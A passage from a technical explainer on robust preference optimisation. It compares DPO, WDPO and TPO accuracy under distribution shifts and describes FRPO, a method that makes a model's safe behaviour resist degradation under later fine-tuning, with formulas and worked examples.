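Increasing the margin $m$ always lowers the loss in ordinary DPO, but the loss in this version has its minimum at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho^S}{\rho^S}$, or about 2.9 when $\rho^S = 0.05$. At that margin, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 95 per cent. This version limits only the difference between the two answers, unlike the fixes to the DPO loss that protect the chosen answer directly.

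Jian and Yang tested all three parts on the same emotion data. They sorted the examples into six groups and changed the mixture of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the balance between two reward functions. The table shows Qwen2.5-0.5B's average accuracy in ranking pairs.

| Test | DPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.87 | 84.87 | 86.95 |
| New mixture of groups | 81.80 | 82.72 | 84.61 |
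| Synonyms in the prompts | 83.17 | 85.08 | 85.47 |
| New balance of preferences | 82.93 | 84.01 | 85.44 |
| All three | 82.60 | 84.21 | 85.25 |

Jian and Yang report that TPO also had the best average accuracy in every test on Llama-3.2-1B. But DPO lost only 1.3 points on this model under all three shifts, from 88.75 to 87.44, and WDPO scored below DPO in all five tests. Whether WDPO outperforms DPO therefore depends on the model, even when the task is nearly the same.

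These shifts are all far smaller than a change of domain. The test groups all appeared in training, replacing words with synonyms doesn't change the kind of text, and the new balance uses familiar reward functions.

On the general tests, TPO at its best settings raised IFEval from 51.3 to 53.1 in Llama 1B, from 61.5 to 65.6 in Llama 3B and from 75.4 to 79.6 in Llama 8B. No score on the other five tests changed by more than 1.4 points at any model size. In this study, Llama 8B with plain DPO scored 75.4 on IFEval and 19.5 on a set of hard mathematics problems, about the same as KLDPO in the earlier study. Jian and Yang used different preference pairs and a single pass through the data, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of KLDPO's gain on the 8B model may reflect comparison with an unusually weak DPO run.

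### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

The same mathematics can protect a model against changes to the model itself. Methods such as data selection reduce forgetting only if the developer uses them during the stage that would cause it. The developer of an open model can't control how other people fine-tune it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore build the protection into the earlier reinforcement learning stage. Their method, FRPO, maximises the reward of the worst model that later fine-tuning could produce within a KL radius:

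$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$\pi$ is the model in training and $Q$ the later, fine-tuned one. The worst $Q$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}$, so it favours low-reward answers that the model already gives. For a fixed $\lambda$, FRPO then replaces the average reward in the usual objective with

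$$-\lambda\,\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

Suppose one model's answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 in 80 per cent of attempts and 0 in the rest, while another model's answers always earn 0.8. Their average rewards are equal, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the formula gives 0.59 for the inconsistent model and 0.8 for the consistent one. In the worst case within the radius, fine-tuning could make the inconsistent model give zero-reward answers 65 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning within the radius can't lower the consistent model's reward, because that model has no worse answers to make more likely.

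Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safe behaviour in several models during later SFT or reinforcement learning, while the models still learned the new task. They also trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them to write code. After fine-tuning, the FRPO model's accuracy on MATH was 22 per cent higher than that of a model first trained with GRPO.

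The algorithm modifies GRPO and, according to the paper, needs no extra computation, but it gives up some average reward before fine-tuning. For a small radius $\rho$, the robust reward is approximately the average minus $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$. With $\rho = 0.02$, the inconsistent model's score falls from 0.8 to 0.72, so a model that always scores 0.73 would rank higher under this objective, even though it is worse until someone fine-tunes it.

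Sabbaghi and colleagues looked for a realistic radius by giving models of different sizes safety training and then fine-tuning them on GSM8K with settings from mild to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence grew, though less in larger models. Helpfulness had almost collapsed near 0.3 per token, so they took this as the main limit. Over a 100-token answer, that adds up to 30, which is enough for a harmful answer with a starting probability of about one in ten trillion to become the only answer the later model gives. No practical training could guarantee safety against every such change, and in practice $\lambda$ is a setting to tune.

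### Choosing the distance and finding the missing examples

With all these methods, the developer must choose a radius or penalty before knowing what the new inputs will be. A value that is too small doesn't cover the shift that occurs, and one that is too large lowers quality on familiar inputs to protect against mixtures that never arise. WDPO, for example, lost 2 points on unshifted data in the Qwen test. The best value also varies between models. Of the values of $\rho^S$ that Jian and Yang tried, 0.05 gave the best IFEval score for Llama 3B and 0.005 the best for Llama 8B. A few target examples would help the developer choose, but they might be more useful as training data.

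A larger radius can't compensate for a missing domain either. If the dataset of forum and news summaries has no cooking answers, no value of $\tau$ will give cooking any weight, because the KL divergence to a distribution that includes cooking answers is infinite. The Wasserstein distance allows new inputs, but the practical versions cover only small changes. TPO also keeps each pair of answers fixed when it alters a prompt, so the model never trains on an answer in an unfamiliar style. Pseudo-labelling with target data supplies such answers.

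Most of the accuracies above also measure only how well a model ranks finished answers, and a model could rank every pair correctly and still write a summary that never ends. The main exception is IFEval, which checks the form of the model's own output, and both KLDPO and TPO improved scores on it. A more direct test for a new domain would be to train a summariser on many Reddit comparisons and a few from news, with and without reweighting. Its news summaries could then be measured for length, endings and repeated openings as well as win rate.
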